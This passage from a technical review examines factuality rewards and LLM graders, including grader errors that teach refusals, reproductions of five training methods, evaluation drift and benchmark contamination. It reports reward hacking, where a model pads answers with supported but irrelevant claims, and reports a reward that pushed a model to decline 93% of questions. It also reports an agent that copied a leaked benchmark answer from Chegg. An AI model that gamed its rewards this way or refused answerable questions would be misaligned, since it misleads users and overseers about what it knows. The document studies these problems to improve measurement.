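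The share of right answers a grader rejects within a category matters more than its average across all categories. In one experiment with artificial graders, rejecting 80% of the right answers to one kind of question raised refusals on new questions of that kind by 39 percentage points, while rejecting 50% raised them by 10. A grader that searches the web and rejects few right answers overall could therefore still teach a model to refuse questions about founders with no online record, if it rejected nearly every claim about them.

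Nobody has shown this for long answers. A model writing about a library can leave out the founder without refusing the whole question, and a single rejected claim lowers Chen and colleagues' precision reward only slightly. The pressure to give up a category would be weaker than in the quiz experiments, where an accepted answer received a reward of 1 and a rejected one received 0. Yue and Vance tried one other task, which involved open-ended requests, but the graders' errors did not concentrate on any category, so Yue and Vance could not test whether models would pick up such a pattern.

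Their quiz results have limits too. Both lost categories came from PopQA, each combination of model and grader had only two to six runs, and the trained models were small and used low-rank adapters. The effect was weaker in three smaller models. The researchers chose the capitals test after noticing that graders rejected answers about capitals in the training data, so it is a good test of whether the error spreads but a poor guide to how many other categories a typical grader would damage.

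### Five published methods, trained again

Systematic errors can also come from a reward that measures the wrong thing. Amatya and colleagues looked for this problem while trying to reproduce five methods for making models more factual. They first tested each method under conditions close to the original ones, then used the same model and tests for all five.

FLAME and FactAlign train on answers that an automatic checker has scored in advance. KnowRL rewards correct short answers and gives partial credit for declining to answer. FAITH adds an estimate of what the model knows to the prompt. The fifth method is from Chen and colleagues, and Amatya and colleagues call it FactGRPO.

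None of the methods' results were reproduced in full. FLAME again improved factuality, but its answers won only 37.7% of helpfulness comparisons, compared with 51.2% in the original paper. FactAlign's released model scored 2.7 points higher than its starting model, but a new training run without part of the original data lowered the score by 2.6 points. The next table gives one main measure for each method. The measures in the second and third columns differ between methods, so only the last column can be compared across methods.

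| Method | Published gain, in points | Gain when repeated | Biography precision, common test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B | | | 35.1% |
| FLAME | 5.6 (biography FActScore) | 2.6 | 33.8% |
| FactAlign | 24.8 (SAFE score) | −2.6 | 34.3% |
| KnowRL | 2.6 (accuracy when answering) | 3.7 | 28.1% |
| FactGRPO | 21.2 (biography precision) | 1.1 | 34.2% |
| FAITH | 1.2 (precision on known questions) | 0.3 | 37.4% |

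No method substantially improved results on the common tests, which were two long-answer and two short-answer sets. FAITH's 37.4% comes from answers averaging 0.6 claims, because its training on short answers cut biographies from 274 words to 3. FactGRPO made one small but significant gain in a combined score after irrelevant claims were removed. The gain was no longer significant when Amatya and colleagues changed the number of claims expected in a full answer.

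The successful reproduction of KnowRL shows how a higher score can mislead. On 500 SimpleQA questions, training raised the accuracy of KnowRL's released model from 2.00% to 5.71%, counting only the questions it attempted. But the model became far more cautious without learning to answer more questions correctly. It declined 93% of the questions, up from 10%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Its wrong answers also fell, from about 440 to 33, which many users would welcome.

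The reward encouraged refusals. A correct answer scored 2, a wrong one −1 and a refusal 1. If the chance of being right is p, answering scores 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, on average, so refusing scores higher whenever p is below two-thirds.

These results don't overturn Chen and colleagues' finding of a 23.1-point average gain in precision. Amatya and colleagues trained for 400 steps, about a tenth of the original number, and adjusted only small adapters instead of the full model. Their gains of 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on another set are not surprising for so short a run. They also trained each method only once and had to replace some missing data and models. They did show that the gains are not easy to get with limited training, which matters to teams that hope to copy the methods on a small budget.

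The common tests don't show that reinforcement learning caused the worst losses. FactGRPO's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, was 23.1%, compared with 41.6% for the untrained model. But accuracy had already fallen to 23.6% in the preceding stage, when the model learned to copy example answers, and it fell only another 0.5 points during reinforcement learning.

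### How filler claims earn reward

Chen and colleagues noticed early on that a model could earn a high reward by changing the subject. When asked who Leon Wildes was, one model identified him as an immigration attorney, wrote that it had few details, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. Such filler claims don't address the question, but the search results support them, so VeriScore counts them like any other supported claims.

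Take the earlier description of the library, with 15 supported claims out of 20, and the first term of Chen and colleagues' reward, F/(T + 1). Suppose the model adds true statements about public libraries in general:

| Change to the answer | First term of the reward |
|---|---|
| None | 15/21 = 0.714 |
| One false claim corrected | 16/21 = 0.762 |
| Four filler claims added | 19/25 = 0.760 |
| Twenty filler claims added | 35/41 = 0.854 |

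Adding four filler claims raises the reward almost as much as correcting a mistake, and is much easier. Each added claim that is supported raises the factuality term, even if every claim was already right, because the extra 1 in the denominator then matters less. The incentive to add filler would therefore remain even without the separate reward for detail.

The incentive is strongest when the model has no information about the subject, because a response that admits this and makes no checkable claims gets 0 from the first term. In one biography that Amatya and colleagues print, which scored 0.93, the model wrote that it had no information about the garden designer Diego Suarez, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones.

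The answer came from a run without the preference term, but even with that term, an honest admission could receive a reward of at most 0.1. A second run with the full reward behaved much like the first, and the preference term contributed only about 0.03 of an average reward near 0.3. The term had more effect in Chen and colleagues' longer training.

Amatya and colleagues call the result reward hacking, meaning that the model raises its reward without doing what the reward is meant to encourage. They have strong evidence that the formula rewards filler, but only weak evidence that training increased it. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained at least one supported but irrelevant claim, at the low end of the 36% to 46% range for methods that wrote long answers. FactGRPO averaged about 1.1 such claims per biography, compared with 1.4 for the untrained model. On the other long-answer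 set, it averaged 4.4, compared with 4.0 for the untrained model. The automatic labels used for these counts also mark many relevant claims as irrelevant, so the true amount of filler is probably lower.

Chen and colleagues' most precise model drifted towards less relevant facts, which is better evidence that training can exploit this reward. Amatya and colleagues' model had a tenth of the training, which may have been too little for it to learn to exploit it.

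### Checks before and after training

A team can look for lost categories before training. Yue and Vance suggest collecting answers that the untrained model gives with near-total agreement, having the grader score them, and counting the rejections for each kind of question. About nine in ten such answers were right, so frequent rejection is a warning sign even without human labels. The strict graders rejected 75% of the confident answers about former states, compared with 39–46% of all confident answers.

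The result depends on how finely the team divides its questions. Among the ten kinds of PopQA question that Yue and Vance compared for Llama, questions about capitals had the lowest rejection rate, at 18%, because most concerned familiar countries. Former states stood out only when counted separately. The count also predicted almost nothing about which kinds of question Llama would refuse at the milder matched setting, so a clean result before training doesn't replace a later check.

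After training, the team can take questions that the original model answered correctly and compare how often the trained model refuses them in each category. Blocking the refusal and forcing an answer then shows whether the model still has the knowledge. For long answers, the closest check is to count claims of each kind before and after training. If the model used to name the founder when describing a small library and no longer does, it may have learned to omit founders from the grader's false alarms about people like Ada Finch, even if its precision has risen.

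Claim counts and refusal rates also need to appear beside any precision score, where they would reveal both FAITH's three-word biographies and KnowRL's two correct answers. Detecting filler requires a separate relevance check, preferably on a sample that includes obscure or invented people, because going off topic raises the score most when the model has no facts about the person. Automatic relevance labels are unreliable, so someone should read the claims that the program removes.

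A grader from another model family, kept out of training, can catch answers that only the training grader scores highly. In Yue and Vance's runs, comparing the two graders showed the 34-point difference on training questions but almost no difference on new ones. A team that tests only on new questions would therefore miss most of the memorised mistakes.

A second grader is much less useful for finding categories where right answers are wrongly rejected, because graders from different laboratories rejected many of the same right answers. To find these categories, the team needs reference answers or people with better sources. It can also train a comparison model on labels from the answer key, with random rejections added at the grader's rate, as Yue and Vance did. If that model still answers a category of questions that the model trained on the grader's labels refuses, the pattern of the grader's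 rejections is the likely cause.

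## How changes in the evidence and the grader move benchmark scores

A factuality score can change even when the tested model stays the same. The cause may be a change in the grader model, the search service the grader uses, the pages on the web, or the conventions for turning verdicts into a score.

Suppose a grader rejected the claim about Ada Finch last year and accepts it today. The grader's developer may have released a new version that can read scanned documents. The team may have switched to a search service that covers the town archive's website. Or the archive may have put the minute book online, where even the old grader and search service would find it. All three cause drift, a change over time in the verdicts on the same claims. A change in scoring conventions can move a score without changing any verdict, for example if researchers now expect a full answer to contain 25 supported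 claims instead of 20.

### How a grader update can look like a better model

Suppose 10% of a model's claims are false, and the grader has the error rates from the planted-error test by Obeso and colleagues. It wrongly flags 15.8% of true claims (f = 0.158) and misses 19.4% of false ones (m = 0.194). The grader then correctly flags 0.10 × 0.806, or 8.1%, of all claims and wrongly flags 0.90 × 0.158, or 14.2%, for a measured error rate of 22.3%. If the developer updates the grader and f falls to 0.10 while m stays the same, wrong flags fall to 9.0% of all claims. The measured error rate drops by almost a quarter, to 17.1%, although the model has not changed.

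The old grader would have reported 17.1% only if the model's share of false claims had fallen from 10% to about 2%. The update could also hide a decline in the model's accuracy. If 17% of its claims were now false, the updated grader would report 22.0%, almost the same as the old score.

Now add a second model, B, with 15% false claims:

| | False claims | Measured by the old grader | Measured by the updated grader |
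|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 22.3% | 17.1% |
| Model B | 15% | 25.5% | 20.6% |

Both graders put A ahead, by 3.2 and 3.5 points. But a team that scored A last year and B this year would compare 22.3% with 20.6% and choose B, the worse model. Scoring both models with the same grader avoids this mistake, as long as the grader's error rates are the same for both models.

### Changes in the grader

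Many graders are commercial models, which their providers update and withdraw. When Amatya and colleagues reproduced FLAME, they used gpt-4-turbo as the judge because the original, gpt-4-1106-preview, was no longer available. The judge compared answers for helpfulness, not factuality, but losing a factuality grader would cause the same problem. Amatya and colleagues can't tell how much of the fall in FLAME's win rate comes from the newer judge, because they also had to replace FLAME's reward models and trained it only once. With the original judge, they could have graded their answers again and ruled out the change of judge as an explanation.

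They measured the effect of a different judge directly on short answers, by grading the same ones with GPT-4o and with gpt-oss-120b, an open model. Up to a third of the labels on TruthfulQA changed, but accuracy moved much less:

| Method | Accuracy according to GPT-4o | Accuracy according to gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B | 41.6% | 46.6% |
| FLAME | 42.4% | 47.1% |
| FactAlign | 43.5% | 46.9% |
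| KnowRL | 40.3% | 45.9% |
| FactGRPO | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| FAITH | 17.0% | 18.6% |

Many of the changes must have cancelled out or switched an answer between "incorrect" and "not attempted", which doesn't affect accuracy. Under both judges, FactGRPO and FAITH did serious damage. But the first four rows differ by at most 3.2 points under either judge, while changing the judge moved each of them by 3.4 to 5.6 points. FLAME and FactAlign also swapped places in the ranking. On SimpleQA, no method's accuracy moved by more than 0.4 points, though only 3% to 5% of answers were correct, which left little room for change.

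Even an unchanged grader gives varying results. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. The effect on the score can still be small, since one extra claim makes two lists differ. When they used SAFE to score one model twice on 64 prompts, the results differed by 1.5 points, with a confidence interval from −2.1 to 5.0. A larger test reduces this random variation, but on a test of this size, a change of one or two points is no evidence that the model or the grader has changed.

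Researchers can at least state exactly which grader they used. Mao and colleagues scored SimpleQA with gpt-4o-2024-08-06, whose name includes the version's date. They scored AA-Omniscience, a second test of factual knowledge, with gemini-2.5-flash, whose name has no date. Later researchers can identify the version they need from a dated name, but they can't use that version once the provider withdraws it. Mao and colleagues also used the dated GPT-4o to set rewards during training. They warn that a weaker grader may accept very long wrong answers and so teach the model to write them. Replacing the grader can therefore change the trained model as well as its score.

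The name of a scoring method is not enough to identify the grader, since teams run the same method with different models and instructions. Valjakka and colleagues found with GPT-5.4 that new instructions alone can greatly change how many correct answers a judge rejects.

### Changes in the search service

On 11 August 2025, Microsoft retired its public Bing Search APIs, which let other companies' programs query the search engine. PPC Land (2025), a news site about online marketing, reports that Microsoft gave three months' notice and that the closure applied to existing customers as well. According to Neowin's *Microsoft pulls plug on Bing Search APIs* (2025), competing search engines such as DuckDuckGo had also used the service, so a closure like this can affect a grader whose developers never dealt with Microsoft.

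It also makes older research harder to repeat. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) used Bing and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, to look for benchmark questions that models might have seen in training. The Bing queries cost about $900 at around $15 per thousand, which implies roughly 60,000 queries. The report found that between 1% and 47% of the test set was contaminated, depending on the benchmark. Anyone who repeats the check today needs a different search service. If the result differs, they won't know whether the web has changed or the new service finds different pages.

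Services that stay open also change. On 14 September 2025, Google stopped supporting a setting that returned 100 results per query. PPC Land reports that Google gave no notice and that companies measuring search rankings now need ten queries to get the same data. SAFE and VeriScore get their Google results through Serper, so they depend on both companies. This change may not have affected VeriScore, which reads at most ten results per claim. A change in how Google ranks pages would be harder to notice, because the grader would still receive ten results per claim, even though the results were different.

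To measure the effect of the evidence source, Amatya and colleagues took the claims that VeriScore had checked through web search and had the same verifier check them against the subject's article in a 2023 copy of Wikipedia. For each claim, a keyword search selected short passages from the article. Precision fell by about twenty percentage points for every method that wrote long answers. For the untrained model, it fell from 35.1% to 14.0%, and about 27% of its claims received a different verdict.

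The web supported nearly all the claims that Wikipedia did, but Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web did. A short article leaves out much of what is known about a person, so some of the claims that Wikipedia didn't support must be true. The web covers more but also contains more false pages. So neither 35.1% nor 14.0% is the share of claims that are true.

The ranking also changed. With web search, FLAME and FactGRPO scored below the untrained model, but with Wikipedia they scored above it, and FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant. The two-model example assumed that the grader's error rates were the same for both models, but this can easily be false when the evidence changes. A grader using Wikipedia raises more false alarms for a model that gives true details found only elsewhere than for one that keeps to the main facts, so changing the evidence can reverse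 two models' ranking even if the same grader scores them on the same day.

### Changes in the web pages

New pages can correct a grader's errors, as the minute book would if the archive published it, or cause new ones, as a page with an invented claim about Ada Finch would. To measure this drift, researchers would have to check the same claims on two dates with the same grader and search service. Amatya and colleagues' comparison doesn't measure it, because they replaced one source with another.

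Benchmark answers that leak onto searchable pages are a better-documented problem. A model that searches the web during a test may find the question together with its answer. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Tongyi Deep Research, an open system that searches the web over several steps before it answers. They gave it questions from six medical benchmarks, recorded every page it opened, and had DeepSeek V4 Pro judge whether each page gave away the answer. Measured against human labels on one benchmark, the judge found 83% of the leaks and had no false positives.

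Their counts give the following shares:

| Benchmark | Questions | Questions where the system found the answer |
|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 8% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical subset | 149 | 2% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 1% |

MedMCQA's questions come from medical entrance exams and appear on many revision sites. In another case, the system found the answer to a MedQA question on the homework site Chegg, then abandoned its own reasoning and gave that answer.

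Leaked answers raised the overall score by less than the 24% might suggest, because the system would have answered many of those questions correctly anyway. It scored 87.3% on all the MedMCQA questions, and Wang and colleagues' figures imply a score of about 84.7% on those without a leaked answer. The 2.6-point difference is a rough estimate of the effect, because questions with and without leaked answers may not be equally difficult. The system got only 62% right on the 115 questions where it found the question's text but not its answer, so either finding the text alone didn't help or these questions were unusually hard. Wang and colleagues estimate the score inflation at up to 4% for the subset of Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test.

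These results also vary widely between systems. Tongyi Deep Research found the answers to only 3% of the MedQA questions, but Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both question and answer for 60 of a sample of 100. A low rate for one system therefore doesn't ensure that a benchmark is safe to use with another.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and examined the snippets from the first five results. The correct answer appeared in the snippets for 25.3% of the questions. Many of these matches are probably not leaks, since a page about cell division will contain the word "mitosis" whether or not its author has seen the test. The share fell to 13.8% when much of the question's wording also had to appear. This shows how easily an ordinary search can turn up test material, though it doesn't prove that a model would find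 and use the page.

Leaks can make scores rise over time without any change in the model. Older benchmarks tend to be more exposed, which Wang and colleagues attribute to people having had more time to copy and discuss them. The risk is greatest for models that search while answering. Wang and colleagues did not study graders, but a grader that searches could have the same advantage when a team tests it on public claims with human labels. If it finds the labels online, its measured error rates will be lower than on unpublished claims.

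### Changes in how researchers count

VeriScore's recall depends on K, the number of supported claims expected in a full answer. Because K is usually the median for the models under test, a model's score depends partly on which other models it is tested with. Amatya and colleagues scored the same biographies with the values of K from five different groups of models:

| Models in the group | K | Untrained Llama-3.1-8B | FactGRPO | FAITH |
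|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, including five versions of FAITH | 5 | 0.442 | 0.464 | 0.164 |
| 10 | 14 | 0.398 | 0.430 | 0.068 |
| 9 | 20 | 0.371 | 0.399 | 0.049 |
| 6 | 23 | 0.357 | 0.382 | 0.043 |
| 1 | 29 | 0.331 | 0.347 | 0.034 |

FAITH's answers are only a few words long, so including five versions of it lowers the median to 5. The untrained model's score is then 0.11 higher than when K is 29, even though its answers and the verdicts on them are the same. FactGRPO scores higher than the untrained model throughout, but its lead varies from 0.016 to 0.032. Precision doesn't depend on K, so changing K doesn't affect it.

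Researchers can give an answer with no checkable claims a precision of zero or leave it out of the average. On Alpaca-Fact, a set of requests for factual information, FAITH's precision is 10.1% by the first rule and 78.1% by the second. FActScore leaves out answers in which the model declines to reply, while Amatya and colleagues count answers without claims as zero. The choice makes little difference for models that nearly always write something checkable, but it can determine the ranking of a model that often doesn't.

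Researchers must also decide whether to count supported claims that don't address the question. Removing them lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact for the methods that wrote long answers. Because the automatic relevance labels are unreliable, these drops are upper limits on the effect of irrelevant claims.

Papers on short answers define hallucination differently. Valjakka and colleagues list several earlier rules based on ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. Qiu and Miikkulainen (2024) counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.3, while Yin and colleagues (2024) mainly required at least 0.5. Suppose the reference answer is "Wout Weghorst" and the reply is "It was the Dutch striker Wout Weghorst". The reply contains both words of the reference, but they make up only two of its seven words.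 The harmonic mean of these two proportions gives a score of 0.44, so the reply is correct under the first rule and a hallucination under the second.

A benchmark's prompts can also change while its name stays the same. To evaluate FactAlign, Amatya and colleagues used a version of LongFact whose prompts a model had generated in 2026 instead of 2024. The new prompts shifted the same models' scores by about 19 points, roughly seven times the gain they measured for FactAlign's released model. They could have learned almost nothing about the effect of training by comparing that model's new score with its starting model's old score.

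### Which comparisons are still valid

Amatya and colleagues conclude that these choices affect scores more than the training methods do, which is true of the methods' gains but not of their worst losses. Switching to Wikipedia moved biography precision by about twenty points, while the largest gain from any method was 2.3 points and came from FAITH's very short answers. But FactGRPO and FAITH lost about 18 and 25 points on TruthfulQA, whereas changing the judge moved no method's accuracy by more than 6.3 points.

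A large shift in scores doesn't by itself invalidate a comparison between models. If a new grader adds five points to every model's score, the differences between the models stay the same. It is therefore safest to compare scores produced with the same grader, evidence and conventions, preferably on the same prompts.

Amatya and colleagues' test of FactAlign shows how much it can help to compare models prompt by prompt. They first scored the released model and its starting model separately and found a 2.7-point gain, which was within the variation between two runs on one model. They then scored both models' answers to the same 190 prompts in one session and compared them prompt by prompt. The gain was again 2.7 points, but the confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 4.2, so chance was an unlikely explanation. When they replaced web search with a copy of Wikipedia from 2021, the gain was 3.1 points,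 so FactAlign's advantage didn't depend on which of the two sources they used.

The biography rankings depended on the source of evidence, so a single joint session isn't always enough. A small lead is more convincing if it also appears with a different grader or source. Even then, only an audit can show how often both graders make the same mistake.

Scores from different papers or years are much harder to compare, even for the same model. Chen and colleagues reported a biography precision of 25.9% for the untrained Llama-3.1-8B. When Amatya and colleagues repeated the experiment, the model scored 35.8%. The two results on Alpaca-Fact were much closer, at 60.2% and 61.9%, so subtracting a fixed amount from the newer scores wouldn't make them comparable. Some of the difference may come from the model's answers. On Alpaca-Fact, it averaged 30.7 supported claims per answer in the original tests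 but only 20.0 in the later ones, which suggests its original answers were longer.

Such differences can badly distort the apparent effect of training. Chen and colleagues' trained model scored 47.1% on biographies, 21.2 points above their own result for the untrained model but only 11.3 points above Amatya and colleagues' result for it.

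## Keeping labels, scores and training runs repeatable

To compare an old model fairly with a new one, a team needs to use the same grader and the same evidence for both. A year later, the provider may have withdrawn the grader and the web pages used as evidence may have changed, so the team has to save what it will need for the comparison when it produces the labels.

### What to save with each verdict

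For the claim about Ada Finch, a useful record would look like this (the details are invented):

| What to save | Example |
|---|---|
| The claim and its original sentence | "Ada Finch founded the library in 1911." |
| The grader's version, instructions and settings | a dated model name, the full prompt, temperature 0.1 |
| The date and the search service | 12 March 2026, Google results through Serper |
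| Every query | "Ada Finch library founder" and two variants |
| The text of every page the grader read | the library's website and a county directory |
| The verdict and the passage behind it | insufficient information; no passage |

If a new grader accepts the claim next year, the team can rerun it on the saved pages. If the label goes back to "insufficient information", the change came from the search results. If the grader still accepts the claim, the change came from the grader, which may have found something in the pages that the old one missed or may have relied on memory. This tests only how the grader reads, not how it searches. A new grader might have searched for the town archive's minute book, and the saved pages can't show what that query would have returned.

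Saving links is not enough. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built a test for models that search in several steps, and had OpenAI's o3 supply links to supporting pages for 1,142 questions. They dropped 137 questions because o3 had invented a link or their program couldn't download a page.

For *CMASS*, a collection of search tests, Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026) save each query, document identifier and quotation, then run a script to check that every quotation appears in its document. The script costs almost nothing to run and catches invented quotations, but a person or a model still has to judge whether the passage supports the claim. The researchers also save their agents' decisions, because rerunning the agents could change a decision even if the documents stayed the same.

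Search results are cheap to store. A training run like that of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues makes roughly 600,000 searches. If pages are as long as the average BrowseComp-Plus document, about 32,000 characters, saving ten full pages per search would take about 190 gigabytes before compression. If the grader reads only titles and snippets, the saved results would take far less space.

Training settings should be recorded too. When Amatya and colleagues reproduced KnowRL, they found that its released configuration used smaller adapters than the paper described and a learning rate ten times as high. After KnowRL's preparatory training stage, the model ended training refusing about 0.2% of questions with the paper's settings and 98% with the released ones. For their own runs, they list software versions, random seeds and the dates of calls to commercial models, and mark any value they did not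 record as missing. A program can record most of this automatically, but it can't be reconstructed later. The FAITH team told Amatya and colleagues that one of its configurations was lost.

### What an open-weight grader costs in accuracy

Recording a commercial grader's name doesn't keep it available. A team can download a model with open weights and run the same version for years, on its own hardware. The usual objection is that open models are less accurate. How much less depends on whether the grader has to find the evidence or only read it. Chen, Ma and colleagues tested both on their 830 questions:

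| Model | Correct when it has to search | Correct when given the documents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 35.4% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-32B (open weights) | 10.4% | 83.3% |

These are 2025 models answering questions, which is a different task from grading claims, but searching remains difficult. On 80 questions adapted from the same benchmark, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues report scores of 85.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 27.5% for the open Gemma 4 31B and 16.3% for the open Qwen 3.5 9B.

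Training can close much of the gap between open and commercial graders. Zheng and colleagues measure graders by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. On FaStFact-Bench, the open Qwen3-8B scored 54.3 without training or search. After they trained it as EAVer and gave it Google search, it scored 74.1, compared with 72.2 for Claude Opus 4.8 without search. They did not test Opus with search, so it is still unknown how much grading quality is lost by choosing EAVer over the best available grader. EAVer also learned from examples that Opus wrote, so its standard partly depends on a commercial model.

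Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient Rubric-Based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs*, compared a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with an open one, Qwen3-235B, at judging whether an answer contains given facts. Gemini's labels matched people's judgments more often, even though each Qwen label was the majority of several votes. They report an advantage of 24.9%, but it is unclear whether this is a share of all labels. They then trained an open model with 4 billion parameters on Gemini's labels and report that it performs about as well as a model with over 200 billion.

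A sensible compromise is to let a frontier model search, save the pages it reads, and have an open model grade the claims using those pages. The open model's score is repeatable, but the model needs its own human audit because its error rates will differ from the frontier model's.

Even with fixed weights, a grader can give different verdicts on the same answer if it samples its words at random. Haas and colleagues used this to find weaknesses in SimpleQA's grading instructions. They graded each answer ten times at a high temperature and read the answers whose grades disagreed most. One question asked how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify in an hour. The reference answer was 200, and a model had answered three a minute, or 180 an hour. The instructions were unclear about whether that was close enough, so the benchmark now includes acceptable ranges. The check takes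 ten grader calls per answer but no searches.

### The live web or a frozen corpus

A team can also keep the evidence constant by replacing the live web with a frozen corpus, a stored set of documents. *BrowseComp-Plus* does this for BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 very hard questions that models normally answer by searching the web. *CAFE* (2026) notes that live search is closer to real use but that its changing results limit controlled comparison.

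Fourteen students spent over 400 hours checking whether the corpus documents supported every clue in each of 1,005 questions, or about 24 minutes per question. They approved 830. Including the questions dropped before this check, the benchmark lost about a third of the original set. Chen, Ma and colleagues then added misleading pages from Google searches, bringing the corpus to 100,195 documents. *CORE* (2026) uses the same 830 questions and documents, so researchers can compare its results with earlier ones.

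They also need to use the same search method. When GPT-5 searched the corpus with BM25, a standard keyword method, it answered 55.9% of the questions correctly. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which matches texts by meaning, it answered 70.1%. The choice can even reverse a ranking:

| Model | Keyword search | Search by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |

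A small corpus may also exaggerate the benefit of better search. When Chen, Ma and colleagues expanded theirs to 9.8 million documents, Qwen3-32B's gain from searching by meaning fell from 6.9 points to 1.7. The ranking of the methods stayed the same, as they conclude, but they tested this only on two weak models.

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues wanted a corpus that nobody had assembled around the questions, so they searched ClimbMix for evidence for the 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions. ClimbMix has 553 million documents collected for training language models, and its search index takes up 559 gigabytes. Only 80 questions passed their checks, 37 of them without changes to the question or answer. ClimbMix may contain evidence for some of the others, since the keyword search could have missed it and the checks required support for every detail. But the result shows that even a large frozen corpus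 can leave many questions without adequate support.

A frozen corpus also goes out of date. One of the tests in *CORE* uses a copy of Wikipedia from 1 November 2023. A grader restricted to that copy would find no evidence for a true claim about an election in 2025, and might find outdated evidence for a false one. If the town archive's minute book isn't in the corpus, every rerun will repeat the false alarm about Ada Finch, but the team can add the book to the corpus, which it couldn't do with Google's results.

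Models also learn more of the answers over time. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 52.5% of the 80 adapted questions without search. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues point out that this doesn't show whether it had memorised the questions or knew the subjects. In either case, a high score on an old frozen benchmark is weaker evidence that a model can find and use documents, so the researchers report scores with and without search.

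A frozen corpus is usually the better choice for training and comparing methods. A team whose users ask about current events also needs a live test, with the test date reported beside the score.

### Answers fixed in advance

A grader that has reference answers doesn't need to search. SimpleQA Verified, the cleaned version of SimpleQA, kept 1,000 of the 4,326 questions by Wei and colleagues. Haas and colleagues resolved conflicts between sources and removed repetitive questions, such as most of the 119 about the founding of Colombian municipalities. They dropped another 809 questions because the publishers of the supporting pages restrict how AI companies use those pages. Some of those facts may appear on very few sites, so this step probably removed many obscure subjects.

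Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, 55.6, when the benchmark came out in September 2025. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Haas and colleagues had removed questions that the leading models of the time all answered correctly, so the set was hard for those models.

Reference answers stay correct for longer if the question specifies a date. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) accepts questions such as who was president of the United States in 1995, but not who is president now.

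Ma and colleagues extend the idea to long answers. They search a fixed collection of web pages for facts that a good answer should contain, and mark each as vital or merely useful. The reward is

reward = (total weight of the facts found in the answer) ÷ (total weight of all listed facts)

Their program also discards passages from the wrong period. If a question asks about the iPhone 17's camera and the collection is older than the phone, similar passages about earlier models don't count. The grader then only has to compare texts, and a rerun uses the same list. But the formula rewards coverage without penalising additional false claims. If the library's list contains its opening in 1911 and its move in 1962, an answer that gives both and adds the false figure of 40,000 books still earns full marks. A team that wants fewer false claims would need a separate check for them.

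### When the grader changes during a training run

Suppose the provider updates a grader halfway through a run, and every answer's reward rises by 0.05. The reward curve jumps as if the model had improved, but the training hardly changes because subtracting the group's average reward removes the increase.

A grader update that affects some kinds of claim more than others changes what the model learns. Suppose the old grader rejected nearly all claims about local founders and the new one, introduced halfway through the run, accepts them. In the first half, the model learns to leave founders out. In the second half, naming a founder would earn a reward, but training can only strengthen answers that the model still writes. If it has stopped naming founders, the better grader may not correct this. Using the same two graders in the opposite order could produce a different model.

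Stored verdicts cause another problem when the grader is updated. To save searches, a program may reuse a verdict when the same claim comes up again. Suppose it has stored the old grader's rejection of "Ada Finch founded the library". After the update, an answer that repeats this sentence gets the stored rejection, while the new grader accepts an answer that says "The library was founded by Ada Finch". The two answers earn different rewards for the same fact, so training favours the second wording. Subtracting the average doesn't remove this difference. The program should therefore store the grader version, prompt and search settings with each verdict and reuse the verdict only when all of them match, which means repeating the searches after an update.

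If a team changes both the grader and something else between training runs, it can't tell which change made the difference. If it tests one reward formula in March and another in June, and the grader changes in May, the second model may be better because of the formula or because of the grader. Scoring both models with the same final test doesn't show which, because they were trained on different graders' verdicts. To find out, the team would have to train with the March formula again using the new grader, which takes another full run.

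Smaller differences between runs make the cause even harder to identify. Amatya and colleagues' two FactGRPO runs differed only in the preference term. GPT-4o gave the two models the same grade on only 80% of TruthfulQA questions, but the difference in their accuracy could be due to chance.

The simplest way to keep labels repeatable is to use one grader version and one source of evidence for the whole run. Zheng and colleagues trained EAVer with a local search index that returned three results per query, because commercial search services vary in speed, availability and results. They switched to Google for the evaluation without retraining. They did not train a second version on live search, so the local index's effect on accuracy is unknown. If a provider withdraws the grader during a run, the team should save the model being trained at that point and treat the rest of the run as a separate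 stage.

### When to relabel a probe's training data

A probe trained once on a grader's labels keeps applying the standard the grader used when it made them. Prasad and colleagues could reuse their probes as the reward in every run, so a difference between two trained models can't come from a change in Gemini or the web during training. However, the probes also reproduce any errors they learned from Gemini and any facts that have since gone out of date.

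New labels may not fix all of these. Suppose the library appoints a new director. A grader that searches the web will soon mark her name correct, but Prasad and colleagues' reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of Gemma, whose training data doesn't include her name. The activations for her name may closely resemble those for an invented one, so the team may need a newer base model as well as new labels.

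Replacing the base model doesn't by itself require relabelling. The team can run the old labelled answers through the new model and train a probe on its activations without any new searches. Relabelling makes more sense when the facts have changed, an audit finds a kind of claim that the grader often gets wrong, or a new grader has clearly lower error rates on human-checked claims.

Relabelling everything for Prasad and colleagues' probes would again cost about $58,000 in searches. Relabelling only claims that go out of date, such as current office holders and sports records, would be cheaper. The team should replace all of these labels at once, since mixing old and new ones would train the probe on two standards. It should also wait until the current experiments are finished, then run the old and new probes on the same answers to see which verdicts have changed.

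### Regrading a fixed set of claims

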